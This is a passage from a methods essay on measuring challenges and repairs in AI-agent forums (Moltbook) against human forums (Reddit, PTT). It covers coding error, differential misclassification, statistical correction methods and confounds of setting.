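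The challenge rate is much more sensitive to the choice of list. The full list matched 13.6% of nested comments on Moltbook and about 7.6% on Reddit. If these rates fell in proportion to the number of challenges, the strict list would match about 3.1% on Moltbook and 2.5% on Reddit. The agents' apparent challenge rate would then fall from 1.8 times the human rate to about 1.25 times.

Changing the LLM annotator had the effect the formula predicts for coders with few false positives. When the stricter Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced GPT-5.4, the gap in repair rates fell by more than half, from 45 to 21 percentage points, while the ratio between the rates fell only from about 20 to 15.

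Both models must have had few false positives on Moltbook. If a coder does better than chance, its false positive rate can't exceed the share of cases it codes as repair. GPT-5.4 coded 2.4% of cases as repair, so its specificity there was at least 97.6%. Its recall can't be inferred from this low rate.

The ratio was less stable in some individual communities. For Showerthoughts and its Moltbook counterpart, ponderings, the repair rates were 34.0% and 2.0% when coded by GPT-5.4, and 10.0% and 1.3% when coded by Claude. Switching from GPT-5.4 to Claude reduced the gap between the two communities from 32 points to 9 and the ratio from 17 to about 8.

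### When a strict rule finds nothing

With the full list, a repair followed 0.3% of Moltbook challenges, or about three in 1,006. With the strict list, none followed any of the 231 challenges. At the same repair rate, 231 challenges would have 0.7 repairs on average, and about half of samples that size would have none. The smaller sample alone could therefore explain the zero, and removing four repair cues made a zero more likely. A stricter annotator has a similar effect. GPT-5.4 found no repairs in one of the five Moltbook communities, and Claude found none in three.

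A ratio is undefined when the lower rate is zero, and the zero itself can make a finding look more certain than it is. Researchers should report the highest true rate that is reasonably compatible with it. If the true repair rate is p, the probability of finding no repairs in n challenges is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

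| Challenges with no repair | Upper limit on the repair rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 231 | 1.3% |
| 457 | 0.65% |
| 1,006 | 0.30% |

In Zhang and colleagues' main results, ponderings, the largest of the five Moltbook communities, had 457 challenges and no detected repairs, so the upper limit on its rate of detectable repairs is 0.65%. The same cue list detected repairs after 2.1% of challenges on Showerthoughts, well above that limit. Dividing the limit by the list's recall of 0.48, to account for repairs the list misses, raises it to 1.4%.

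False challenges weaken the result further. If only 22% of the 457 matches are real challenges, as GPT-5.4's check of the Moltbook cues suggests, the effective sample is about 100 and the upper limit is about 3%, even before the adjustment for recall. The equivalent correction raises the Showerthoughts rate to at most 3.2%, so finding zero repairs may no longer rule out an equal rate. A single repair would also raise the limit. The paper's separate analysis of reply windows gives ponderings a direct repair rate of 0.3%, or one repair in 368 challenges. The upper limit for that rate is 1.3%, twice the limit for zero repairs in the 457 matches.

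In smaller communities, finding zero repairs may be almost no evidence of a lower repair rate. The ai community had 59 challenges and no direct repairs in the same analysis, while r/science had a direct repair rate of 2.6%. If agents had repaired at that rate, there would still have been about a one in five chance of finding no repairs. The formula also assumes that the challenges are independent. If many come from the same threads or agents, the true upper limit is higher.

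### How far prompts and models shift labels

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, tested how much a model's label depends on details that should not matter. They repeatedly asked models which of the same two business plans was more likely to succeed. Restructuring the question without changing its meaning shifted the share of answers favouring one plan by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other wordings. Replacing words with synonyms made little difference. Asking the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of as the company's founder shifted the share by 85 points. When six models answered the same question, the share choosing the first plan ranged from 15% to 100%.

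These figures probably overstate the risk when counting challenges. They come from one forced choice between two plans, made by older models such as GPT-4o. Most messages in a forum are clearly not challenges, and rewording the prompt should mainly affect how the borderline messages are coded.

Prompt wording can still change the measured rate across a whole dataset. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), the Mistral model classified 37.1% of opinions on abortion as opposed under a prompt that emphasized safety and 53.9% under one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The true figure was 67.5%, and every prompt tested gave a lower rate. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) also found that prompts with the same meaning produced different labels, especially in tasks that required interpretation, as coding concessions does.

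Better prompts may shift a model's threshold more than they improve its judgement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, explicit classification rules helped more than any other part of the prompt, but they were associated with an increase of only about three percentage points in agreement with human coders. The shift from lenient to strict errors in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study was much larger, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

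### How often the conclusion changes

A shift in the labels matters most when it changes a study's conclusion. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They used 37 labelling tasks with existing human labels and tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. Whether people challenge more often than agents is a question of the same form. Baumann and colleagues tested each hypothesis with the human labels and then with labels from 18 language models, using at least five prompts per task.

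A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels showed a statistically significant difference that the human labels did not, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction. Averaged over hypotheses with and without a real difference, the error rate was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest, which was barely better than the 53% that random labels would have given.

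Baumann and colleagues also calculated how often at least one combination of model and prompt gave a wrong conclusion.

| Wrong conclusion | Possible with any of the 18 models | Possible with the seven best |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a difference that isn't there | 94.4% | 69.7% |
| Missing a real difference | 98.1% | 68.1% |

For 68.3% of the real differences, at least one combination also reversed the direction. These figures show what a researcher could do by trying many combinations and publishing only one. They do not describe a typical study, because each hypothesis had at least 90 combinations and one bad result was enough for it to be counted.

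The study used GPT-4o-generation models, so current ones probably make fewer of these errors. About half of the hypotheses also came from splitting texts by keyword, which is less typical of real research than comparing authors or parties. But the researchers removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, which are the ones models are most likely to get wrong. The problem also appears in other research. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) cites work by Yang and colleagues on fourteen published studies, in which changing the model often altered the estimates and sometimes changed whether they were statistically significant.

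Wrong conclusions were most common when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance. A large difference, such as challenges in 65% of PTT threads and 21% of Moltbook threads, is therefore less likely to disappear than a small one. But the choice of coder can change even a substantial ratio. Hua and colleagues estimated what their results would be with human annotators' judgments in place of the model's. With the model's codes, PTT's challenge rate per reply was 2.6 times Moltbook's. The estimated ratio was 2.1 with one annotator's judgments, 1.0 with the other's, and 1.6 with only the codes they agreed on. The ratio per thread ranged from 1.6 to 3.6. These estimates were very uncertain because each annotator had coded only 80 replies.

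### Reporting the whole range

Instead of defending one threshold, a researcher can report the result at several. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) takes this approach to LLM annotation, treating variation between defensible designs as part of the uncertainty in a prevalence estimate. A table for repair on Reddit and Moltbook could look like this, from the strictest coder to the most lenient:

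| Coder | Reddit | Moltbook | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cue list | 2.4% | 0 of 231 (upper limit 1.3%) | 2.4 points | Undefined |
| Full cue list | 3.8% | 0.3% (about 3 of 1,006) | 3.5 points | About 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 1.5% (15 of 1,005) | 21 points | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.4% | 2.4% (24 of 1,005) | 45 points | 20 |

Reddit has the higher rate in every row, so the threshold doesn't change the direction of the difference, but it almost entirely determines the size in percentage points. The Moltbook counts are also small, so each ratio is based on few episodes. The rows differ in more than strictness, however, because the cue lists covered only direct repairs by the challenged author, while the models applied a broader definition to a different sample of Reddit episodes. Isolating the effect of the threshold would require applying every coder to the same episodes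 with the same definition.

The researcher should choose the rows and the main result before seeing the rates. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering models and prompts in advance and reporting results from all of them. For simple labels, Camuffo and colleagues suggest three to five wordings of the prompt, two models and 20 repeated runs. That many runs would be expensive for a whole forum but feasible for a sample. At least one prompt should tell the model to mark doubtful cases and another to leave them unmarked, since several neutral wordings may all have similar thresholds.

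The true value can lie outside the range, as it did for every prompt in the abortion example, because the range is not a confidence interval. Each row also needs its own recall and specificity, measured on hand-coded messages from both groups.

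## Unequal coding error on agent and human text

A coder that makes more mistakes on one group's text than on the other's can create a false difference between the groups or hide a real one. Epidemiologists call this unequal error "differential misclassification". The risk is high when researchers compare agents with people, because the two groups often word the same act differently.

### How unequal error creates and hides differences

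Suppose 20% of people's comments and 20% of agents' comments are challenges. A strict coder recognises blunt phrases such as "that's wrong". People use such phrases often, so the coder finds half of their challenges. Agents tend to praise a comment before disputing it, so the coder finds only a fifth of theirs. It also wrongly marks 1% of the other comments in each group as challenges. In total, it marks 0.5 × 20% + 0.01 × 80% = 10.8% of people's comments and 0.2 × 20% + 0.01 × 80% = 4.8% of agents'. People appear to challenge more than twice as often as agents, although the true rates are equal.

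Unequal error can also hide a real difference. The last two rows of the table show two ways this could happen.

| Group | True rate | Recall | Specificity | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 0.5 | 0.99 | 10.8% |
| Agents who challenge equally often | 20% | 0.2 | 0.99 | 4.8% |
| Agents who challenge more often | 50% | 0.2 | 0.99 | 10.5% |
| Agents who challenge half as often | 10% | 0.5 | 0.94 | 10.4% |

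In the third row, the coder misses so many of the agents' challenges that the agents seem to challenge no more often than people do. In the fourth, the agents challenge less often than people, but false positives make up the difference.

The false difference in the first two rows comes from challenges that the coder left unmarked, so checking only the marked comments would not reveal it. About 93% of the marks on people's comments and 83% of those on agents' comments are correct, rates that most researchers would accept.

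If both groups have the same true rate, p, the size of the false difference is:

false gap = p × (difference in recall) + (1 − p) × (difference in false positive rate)

A one-point difference between groups in the false positive rate (1 − specificity) distorts the comparison four times as much as a one-point difference in recall when 20% of comments are challenges, and 49 times as much when 2% are. For rare acts, researchers should therefore worry most about ordinary comments that look like the act in only one group.

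A larger corpus doesn't remove the false gap of 6 points. With 1,000 comments from each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 3.7 to 8.3. With a million from each, it would narrow to about 5.9 to 6.1, even though the true gap is zero.

### Accurate annotators can give wrong effects

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated this problem with 10,000 patient records. Half the patients took a new drug, whose true effect was 1.0 on a logarithmic scale. This meant that about 50% of patients on the new drug and 30% of the others had side effects. They then estimated the effect from the labels of three imaginary annotators, who had to identify the records that mentioned a side effect.

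| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Apparent gap | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (true labels) | 100% | 20 points | 1.0 |
| Reverses 15% of labels at random | 85% | 14 points | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects with the new drug, 1% without it | About 94% | 7 points | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects with the new drug, 30% without it | About 94% | 27 points | 1.43 |

The gaps in points follow from the simulation's settings. The last two annotators are equally accurate but err in opposite directions, and both give worse estimates than the less accurate annotator whose errors are random. If the two groups were agents and people instead of patients, a study using the second annotator would report about a third of the real difference.

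Yang and Wang also had eight language models relabel the texts behind two published studies. In the first, on a literacy programme for young children, human graders' scores gave an effect of 0.44, while the models' scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the graders' did not give the estimate closest to theirs. In the second, on Russian state television, the original study found that reports credited officials with good economic news more than they blamed them for bad news. Labels from two of the eight models reversed this result.

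The simulation shows how unequal error can affect results, but the reanalyses don't show how much of the change came from it. The models might also have interpreted the categories differently from the human coders, especially in the Russian study, where labels from different sources disagreed on 29% to 66% of the texts.

An earlier study, *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023), measured directly whether errors depended on the speaker. It used 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their children. Sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews. ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2 made errors that varied with the characteristics of the person interviewed. Small classifiers trained on the sociologists' codes were more accurate and less biased. The language models are now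 very old and worked from machine translations, so the size of the bias may not carry over to current ones.

Researchers can also misclassify the speakers themselves, which usually makes groups look more alike. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested software that guesses voters' race from their names. When they used each tool's best guess as the voter's race, the measured gap in Democratic registration between white and Black voters was 36% to 65% smaller than the real one. Similarly, if people wrote a fifth of the "agent" comments on Moltbook and behaved as people do elsewhere, a real gap of 15 points between agents and people would appear as 12.

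### The two Moltbook studies err in opposite directions

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to check their cue lists, and Hua and colleagues used two human annotators to check their language model's labels. The checks suggest that the cue list overcounts challenges among agents, while Hua and colleagues' model overcounts them among people.

| What the check found | Human site | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
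| Challenge cues: matches confirmed | 66% | 22% |
| Challenge cues: unmatched comments judged to be challenges | 22.5% | 15% |
| Repair cues: unmatched replies judged to be repairs | 45% | 73% |
| Hua and colleagues' model: challenge labels confirmed | 25% and 42% | 70% and 73% |

In the first row, GPT-5.4 confirmed 33 of 50 matches on Reddit and 11 of 50 on Moltbook. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be chance. Accidental matches in long comments are a plausible reason.

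False positives probably explain why agents on Moltbook seemed more argumentative than people on Reddit. Multiplying each site's challenge rate by the share of matches that GPT-5.4 confirmed lowers it from 13.6% to about 3.0% of nested comments on Moltbook, and from about 7.6% to 5.0% on Reddit, which makes Reddit's rate the higher of the two.

Confirmed matches still leave out the challenges that the list missed. A full estimate adds them:

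true rate = share marked × precision + share unmarked × share of unmarked comments that contain the act

With the second row's figures, this gives about 26% on Reddit and 16% on Moltbook. Both are probably too high, because Zhang and colleagues drew the unmatched comments from threads that contained a challenge, where other challenges are more likely. The difference in the second row is also only three comments (nine out of 40 against six out of 40). The estimate is too rough to establish that people challenge more often than agents, but it does not support the opposite claim.

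The repair cues, by contrast, miss more repairs on Moltbook. Both kinds of error lower the repair rate that Zhang and colleagues measure for agents, since false challenges increase the denominator and missed repairs reduce the numerator. But missed repairs can't explain much of the gap in repair, because so few Moltbook challenges have any reply that could contain one.

All of Zhang and colleagues' figures in the table rely on GPT-5.4, whose own error rate may differ between agent and human text. If it misses polite challenges by agents, for example, the cue list's real precision on Moltbook is higher than 22%.

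Hua and colleagues' model has the opposite problem, with challenge labels that were wrong more often on PTT than on Moltbook, perhaps because of the irony on PTT. These errors inflate the human challenge rate and therefore the gap between the sites. If researchers counted only the confirmed share of the model's labels, challenges would make up 6.6% or 11.0% of relevant replies on PTT, depending on the annotator, and about 7% on Moltbook.

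However, the PTT sample has only 12 replies. Even if they were independent, three confirmed labels would be compatible with a true precision from about 9% to 53%. Three quarters of the replies also came from the Boy-Girl board, compared with about half of the coded threads. The check is good evidence of a problem with the PTT labels, but the sample is too limited to estimate its size reliably.

Whether agent or human text is harder to code depends on the coder, the act and the site the human text comes from, so researchers can't adjust for unequal error by guessing its direction.

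### Two upper bounds do not bound a difference

Zhang and colleagues recognised that false challenges affect their follow-up rate, the share of challenges that receive a reply. They divided each site's rate by the cue list's precision there. This raised Reddit's rate from about 59% to 89.2% and Moltbook's from 1.8% to 8.4%. The gap widened from 57 to 80.8 points, while the ratio fell from about 33 to 11. They concluded that the gap is robust to the difference in precision.

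The division assumes that every reply followed a real challenge and that no false challenge received a reply. Zhang and colleagues point out that each corrected rate is therefore the highest the true rate could be. But subtracting one maximum from another doesn't give a maximum or a minimum for the difference. The true Reddit rate could be well below 89.2% while the true Moltbook rate is close to 8.4%.

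A proper bound has to allow for replies to false challenges. The observed follow-up rate is a mixture:

observed rate = precision × rate for real challenges + (1 − precision) × rate for false challenges

The reply rate for real challenges is lowest if every false match received a reply. On Reddit, 34% of matches are false, so they would account for 34 of the 58.8 replies per 100 matches. The other 24.8 replies would belong to the 66 real challenges, a rate of about 38%. On Moltbook, the rate is highest if no false match received a reply, which again gives about 8%.

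| Assumption | Reddit | Moltbook | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 59% | 1.8% | 57 points |
| No false challenge has a reply on either site | 89% | 8% | 81 points |
| Every false challenge has a reply on Reddit, none on Moltbook | 38% | 8% | 29 points |

The last row is the least favourable pairing for Zhang and colleagues' conclusion. Reddit's rate is still more than four times Moltbook's, so a difference in precision alone can't explain why challenges on Moltbook go unanswered. But the guaranteed gap is 29 points, far less than 81.

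This bound depends on the measured precision being right. With the other inputs unchanged, the list's precision on Reddit would have to be about 45%, not 66%, for Reddit's lowest possible rate to fall to Moltbook's highest. If both precisions were at the bottom of their 95% intervals, about 52% on Reddit and 13% on Moltbook, Reddit's rate would be at least 21% and Moltbook's at most 14%, so Reddit's would still be higher, though only narrowly.

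It also depends on the follow-up rates, and Moltbook's is doubtful. In the sample of 100 Moltbook challenges from the strict cue list, nine had a later comment beneath them, about five times the 1.8% in the main results. At 9%, the highest possible Moltbook rate would stay below 38% as long as at least 24% of the strict list's matches were real challenges. That is likely, since even with the full list 22% of matches were real.

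None of the extreme assumptions is realistic for Reddit. Reddit authors returned beneath ordinary replies almost as often as beneath matched challenges (37.4% against 43.5%). If false and real challenges attracted replies in similar proportions, the true follow-up rate would be about 62%, close to the uncorrected figure. The same calculation gives about 2% for Moltbook. The uncorrected gap is therefore probably closer to the true gap than the "corrected" one is.

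The same approach doesn't work for the comparison of direct repairs. Zhang and colleagues divided Reddit's 2.6% by the precision to get 4.0%, while Moltbook's rate stayed at zero. But of every 100 matches on Reddit, 34 were false challenges and only 2.6 had a detected repair, so in principle all the repairs could have followed false challenges, which would make the Reddit rate zero too. That is very unlikely, but ruling it out requires checking the challenges that led to repairs.

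### Recalibrating the challenge rates on PTT

Hua and colleagues made a fuller correction for their challenge rates. For each site and each label the model assigned, they calculated what share of the replies an annotator had coded as challenges and what share as off-topic. They then applied these shares to all 2,673 coded replies. To allow for the small sample, they repeated the calculation 4,000 times, each time drawing a new set of threads from those the annotators had coded.

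The table gives PTT's challenge rate as a multiple of Moltbook's, with 95% intervals.

| Whose judgment sets the standard | Ratio per reply | Ratio per thread |
|---|---|---|
| The model, uncorrected | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| One annotator | 2.1 (0.4 to 5.9) | 3.6 (1.1 to 8.0) |
| The other annotator | 1.0 (0.3 to 2.4) | 1.6 (0.8 to 2.9) |
| Only codes on which both agreed | 1.6 (0.2 to 5.5) | 2.8 (0.8 to 7.8) |

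Hua and colleagues tried two assumptions about the labels that the annotators had not checked: that the model made no errors there, or that it made the same errors as on aligning replies. The ratio per reply ranged from 1.0 to 2.4 across all eight versions of the correction, and every interval included 1, which would mean no difference. They therefore stopped relying on the rate per reply.

They consider the rate per thread more secure because its ratio stayed between 1.5 and 3.6. However, some of the intervals around those estimates include 1, and the lowest starts at 0.7. The estimates all point towards more challenge on PTT, but the human check is too small to confirm it.

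A few replies can change these estimates a lot. The model removed 159 Moltbook replies as off-topic on its own judgment. The annotators checked nine of them and found between zero and two challenges. If two in nine of the removed replies were challenges, Moltbook would gain about 35 challenges, more than the 24 the model originally found.

The rate per thread is less sensitive to isolated errors, because a thread with several coded challenges still counts if one of them is real. Of the 110 PTT threads with a challenge, 66 had at least three, compared with 3 of the 13 on Moltbook. This suggests that PTT's rate is robust only if errors in the same thread are independent, as the simulation assumed, but in the human check they were clustered.

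The clustering of errors makes Hua and colleagues' estimate less conservative on this measure, although they argue the opposite because clustering confines the errors to fewer threads. Suppose each challenge label has a 25% chance of being right. If errors are independent, a thread with three such labels has a 58% chance of containing at least one real challenge. If the labels in a thread are either all right or all wrong, the chance is only 25%. Ignoring the clustering therefore favours PTT, which has more threads with several challenges.

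At that extreme, ignoring any challenges the model missed, the share of threads with a challenge would fall from 65.1% to 16% or 27% on PTT, depending on the annotator, and from 21.3% to about 15% on Moltbook. The real figures probably lie between these and the published ones.

### Correction with a hand-coded sample

With a better sample, researchers can correct for unequal error instead of only putting limits on it. The oldest method rearranges the formula for the observed rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

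true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

This removes the false difference between the people and the agents in the first example. The corrected rate is (0.108 − 0.01) / 0.49 = 20% for the people and (0.048 − 0.01) / 0.19 = 20% for the agents.

This method needs good estimates of recall and specificity in each group. It becomes unstable when the coder is only slightly better than chance, because the divisor is small. If the researcher estimated the coder's recall on agent text as 0.15 instead of 0.2, the agents' corrected rate would be 27%, and with an estimate of 0.25 it would be 16%. Overestimating the false positive rate can make the corrected rate negative.

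Estimating recall for a rare act requires a large sample. To measure a recall of 0.2 to within 10 percentage points, a researcher needs about 60 real challenges. Finding that many in a random sample would take about 300 comments if 20% are challenges, and about 3,000 if 2% are.

Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos and colleagues) corrects the final estimate without calculating recall or specificity. The researcher runs the coder on the whole corpus, hand-codes a random sample, and adds the sample's average difference between human and automatic labels to the coder's overall rate. Suppose people read 500 of the agents' comments and mark 100 as challenges, while the coder marks 24. The coder's rate in the sample is 15.2 points too low, and adding this to its 4.8% rate for the whole corpus gives 20%.

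This method gives the same 20% here that people found in the sample, but it improves on the human count when the sample is unusual by chance. If the sample happens to contain too many challenges, the automatic coder will usually mark more challenges than it otherwise would, so the difference between the human and automatic labels varies less than the human count does. The gain is greater when the two sets of labels agree more closely.

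For the same reason, correction improves precision least for the group whose text the coder handles worst. In this example, with the best weighting of the automatic labels, 500 hand-coded comments by people give about as much precision as 830 would without the coder. For agents, 500 hand-coded comments give only about as much as 570 would. The corrected agent rate would be unbiased but less certain than the human rate.

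Design-based supervised learning, from Egami and colleagues, uses a similar correction but lets some comments have a higher chance of being selected for checking than others. Its main condition, according to Baumann and colleagues, is that the researcher must know each comment's chance of selection, and none may be zero. If a comment had a one in ten chance and the coder missed a challenge in it, the correction counts that error ten times, once for the comment itself and nine times for similar comments that nobody checked. A sample of only marked comments would break the condition, since unmarked ones had no chance of selection.

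Confidence-driven inference, from Gligorić and colleagues, uses this freedom to focus human coding on comments the model is likely to have mislabeled. The researcher collects a confidence score from the model for each label, then trains a second program to predict errors from the labels and scores. People code a larger share of the doubtful comments, and the calculation gives each of these a smaller weight to compensate. The program also selects some comments at random so that people check confident labels too.

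| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inverting the error formula | Recall and specificity for each group | Unstable when the coder is weak |
| Prediction-powered inference | A random hand-coded sample and automatic labels for the whole corpus | Little gain when the coder is weak |
| Design-based supervised learning | A hand-coded sample with known, nonzero chances of selection | Errors in rarely selected comments have a large effect |
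| Confidence-driven inference | The same, plus confidence scores that help predict errors | Little gain when the model is confidently wrong |

All four can correct a challenge rate directly. A follow-up rate needs an extra step, because coding errors also affect which comments are in the denominator. The researcher can separately estimate the share of comments that are real challenges and the share that are real challenges with a reply, then divide the second by the first.

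### Why the sample must cover both groups

Using one pooled correction for both groups can widen a false difference between them. In the first example, the average recall is 0.35. Applying it to both groups would give corrected rates of 29% for people and 11% for agents. The gap would grow from 6 points to almost 18, although the true gap is zero.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* therefore recommends dividing the hand-coded sample by the groups the study will compare. A simple random sample can leave out a group entirely. Zhang and colleagues searched several million nested comments on Reddit but only 5,666 on Moltbook, so a random sample of 1,000 comments from the combined data would probably include at most one or two by agents.

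The sample can also include more text from the group the model codes worst. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) tested a version of this idea, but its groups were the people rating the texts rather than the people writing them, so the results are only an analogy. The study aimed to estimate how polite or offensive different age groups found the same kinds of message, and GPT-5.2 was least accurate for raters aged 50 and over.

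Their method learned where the model's errors were largest and assigned more of the human ratings there. For politeness, the oldest group received an average of 12.2 ratings instead of 9.2, and the average error in its estimate fell from 13.6 to 11.2 percentage points. But the average error across all age groups rose from 6.4 to 7.1 points, because the other groups had fewer ratings. When comparing agents with people, an imprecise estimate for either group makes the difference imprecise, so a fixed quota of human ratings for each is usually simpler and safer.

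The sample also has to include comments that the model failed to label. Pipal and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a usable answer for only half of the voters. Its answers were correct for 89.3% of those, while a classifier trained on voter records was correct for 78.5% of all voters. But the classifier was correct for 90.0% of the voters that Haiku labeled, because Haiku had mostly left out the hard cases.

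The missing answers also biased the results, because a disproportionate share were for older Black voters. The measured age gap between white and Black voters was 6.0 years larger than the real gap of 4.3 years. Correcting for errors in the labels Haiku did give could not remove this part of the bias. A forum study could have the same problem if a model returned "undecidable" for many of PTT's jokes, or unreadable output for agents' comments that contained code.

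### What correction costs

Correction makes false findings less common but real differences easier to miss. Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using human labels, including design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference. When they replaced some of the model's labels with human ones without correction, they found a difference in 30% to 38% of cases where none existed. Confidence-driven inference reduced this to about the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels.

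But correction also raised the rate of missed effects, by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture. Part of this rise reflects real uncertainty that an uncorrected analysis ignores. An uncorrected analysis treats hundreds or thousands of automatic labels as though they were true, so it produces narrow confidence intervals and finds many differences, both real and false. A corrected analysis has wide intervals when there are few human labels.

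Using the human labels alone often worked at least as well. With 100 labels, the rate of false findings was about 10%. With 1,000, the average rate of wrong conclusions (false findings and missed or reversed effects) was about 20%, lower than for any method that used a model. Correction should help more today if newer models agree better with people. The study also assumed that the human labels had no errors. This is optimistic for challenges, because Hua and colleagues' annotators disagreed about them.

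The loss matters more when the difference between the groups is small. If 25% of people's comments and 10% of agents' were challenges, 100 hand-coded comments from each group would detect the difference about 80% of the time. If the rates were 20% and 15%, the same samples would detect it only about 15% of the time. A study with so few labels should report the interval and avoid concluding that the groups are alike.

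People could do much of the Moltbook coding in both studies by hand. Hua and colleagues' model coded only 463 replies there, and Zhang and colleagues' cue list matched 769 nested comments in the five communities. At two comments a minute, one person could read all 769 in under seven hours. Researchers would then need to estimate errors from a sample only for the human site and for the comments the cue list did not match.

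## Separating the speaker's behaviour from the setting

Even if coders labelled every message correctly, comparing Moltbook with Reddit would still mean comparing agents on one site with people on another. The sites differ in age, in the length of their threads and in what brings users back to a conversation. Separating the speaker from the setting would take four groups:

| | Setting like Reddit's | Setting like Moltbook's |
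|---|---|---|
| People | Reddit | Missing |
| Agents | Missing | Moltbook |

Challenged authors returned after 40.9% of challenges on Reddit and 1.2% on Moltbook. If agents in a setting like Reddit's returned after 40% of challenges, the setting would account for nearly the whole gap, whereas a return rate of 1% would mean that the speakers did. Nobody seems to have studied a whole forum of agents in a setting like Reddit's, or of humans in a setting like Moltbook's. Researchers have instead looked for human data from settings closer to Moltbook's, varied parts of the setting in an experiment, and had models write single messages in human conversations.

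### Younger communities

Moltbook was three weeks old at the end of Zhang and colleagues' snapshot, while the subreddits had existed for years. People might need time to learn that a community expects them to answer objections, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on the first six months of each subreddit.

| | Reddit, 2018–2021 | Reddit, first six months | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that reply to another comment | 66.3% | 56.3% | 6.4% |
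| Challenges with a follow-up | 58.8% | 38.8% | 1.8% |
| Challenged author returned | 40.9% | 39.6% | 1.2% |
| Multi-turn exchange | 38.5% | 33.4% | 0.09% |
| Direct repair found | 2.6% | 2.9% | 0.0% |

The follow-up rate appears 20 points lower in the young communities, probably largely because replies were counted differently. In all five communities, the six-month figure is no higher than the rate at which authors returned, so it probably counts only replies from the challenged author. The comparable figure for the later period is 40.3%, which suggests that the communities' youth made almost no difference.

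This control accounts for the age of the community but not the age of the site. The first members of a new subreddit had often used other parts of Reddit and already knew how discussions there worked. Six months is also about eight times as long as the period the Moltbook snapshot covers. Zhang and colleagues also tried three months, but this left little data for two of the subreddits.

Hua and colleagues used PTT's history to test a similar objection, that users can dispute a community's settled opinion of someone only if they know it, so challenges should become more common as the community matures. They found no significant trend in the share of PTT replies coded as challenges. It was 26.9% in 2013 and 25.8% in 2023, and varied between 18.7% and 33.2% in the years between.

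They conclude that maturity does not explain the gap in challenges. But PTT was already 18 years old in 2013, so a flat rate over the next decade is weak evidence about a forum's first seven weeks. The result is more useful as evidence that mixing many years of human conversation does not distort the baseline, since the choice of years seems to matter little, at least from 2013 onwards.

### Similar places in a thread

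Age is easier to match than thread structure, because agents and people create that structure as they talk. Hua and colleagues compared replies at the same position in their threads. In the first three positions, 24% to 27% of PTT replies were challenges, compared with 7% to 8% on Moltbook. Moltbook's rate rose to 18.5% in the fourth position, but this was only five of 27 replies, and their threads may have lasted that long because somebody disagreed.

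To estimate how many of the authors' returns on Reddit were responses to being challenged, Zhang and colleagues paired each challenge with a reply from the same thread that had no challenge cue and was within one level of it in depth. Authors returned beneath 43.5% of the challenges and 37.4% of the other replies, a difference of only 6.1 points. The difference ranged from 2.3 points in r/buildapc to 8.6 in r/science. After a challenge, multi-turn exchanges were 6.5 points more common and repair cues were 2.9 points more common.

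Local matching made a large difference. In an earlier comparison, Zhang and colleagues chose replies without regard to thread or depth, and authors returned beneath only 28.6% of them. Challenges tend to occur in busy parts of busy threads, where authors come back anyway, so that comparison exaggerated the effect of being challenged.

The 6.1 points are probably an underestimate, because the cue list put some challenges and ordinary replies in the wrong groups. By GPT-5.4's check of the list, the two groups differ by only 43.5 points in their share of real challenges (66% against 22.5%). If false challenges attract the author as often as ordinary replies do, then:

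true difference = 6.1 / (0.66 − 0.225) = about 14 points

Authors would then return after about 48% of real challenges and 34% of other replies. This estimate is rough because it relies on GPT-5.4's judgments of only 90 comments. Even with the correction, most authors who returned on Reddit would have done so without a challenge.

On Moltbook, authors almost never posted again under a reply, whether it challenged them or offered agreement or praise. Their absence after a challenge, and therefore the gap between the sites, is not evidence that agents avoid criticism. To test whether agents respond differently to criticism, a researcher would need a setting where they return often enough to compare the two kinds of reply.

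Zhang and colleagues also compared the same Reddit authors before and after their first challenge. Afterwards, the authors hedged more and wrote longer comments than similar authors who had not been challenged. The researchers then repeated the analysis with a false date, placed a quarter of the way through each author's earlier comments. The changes around the false date were 1.7 to 2.6 times as large as those around the real one. These authors were evidently changing already, and without the false date the researchers could have attributed the changes to the challenge.

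### The agents' checklist

A person on Reddit decides when to come back to a thread, whereas most Moltbook agents come back when a scheduler starts them. *Form Without Function* describes this process for agents that run on OpenClaw, which runs a list of recurring tasks every 30 minutes by default. Installing Moltbook adds a task to the list, which is to download a file of instructions from Moltbook's server and follow them. The agent checks the feed, may comment or post, and moves on. According to the study, the agent keeps no memory of Moltbook between sessions.

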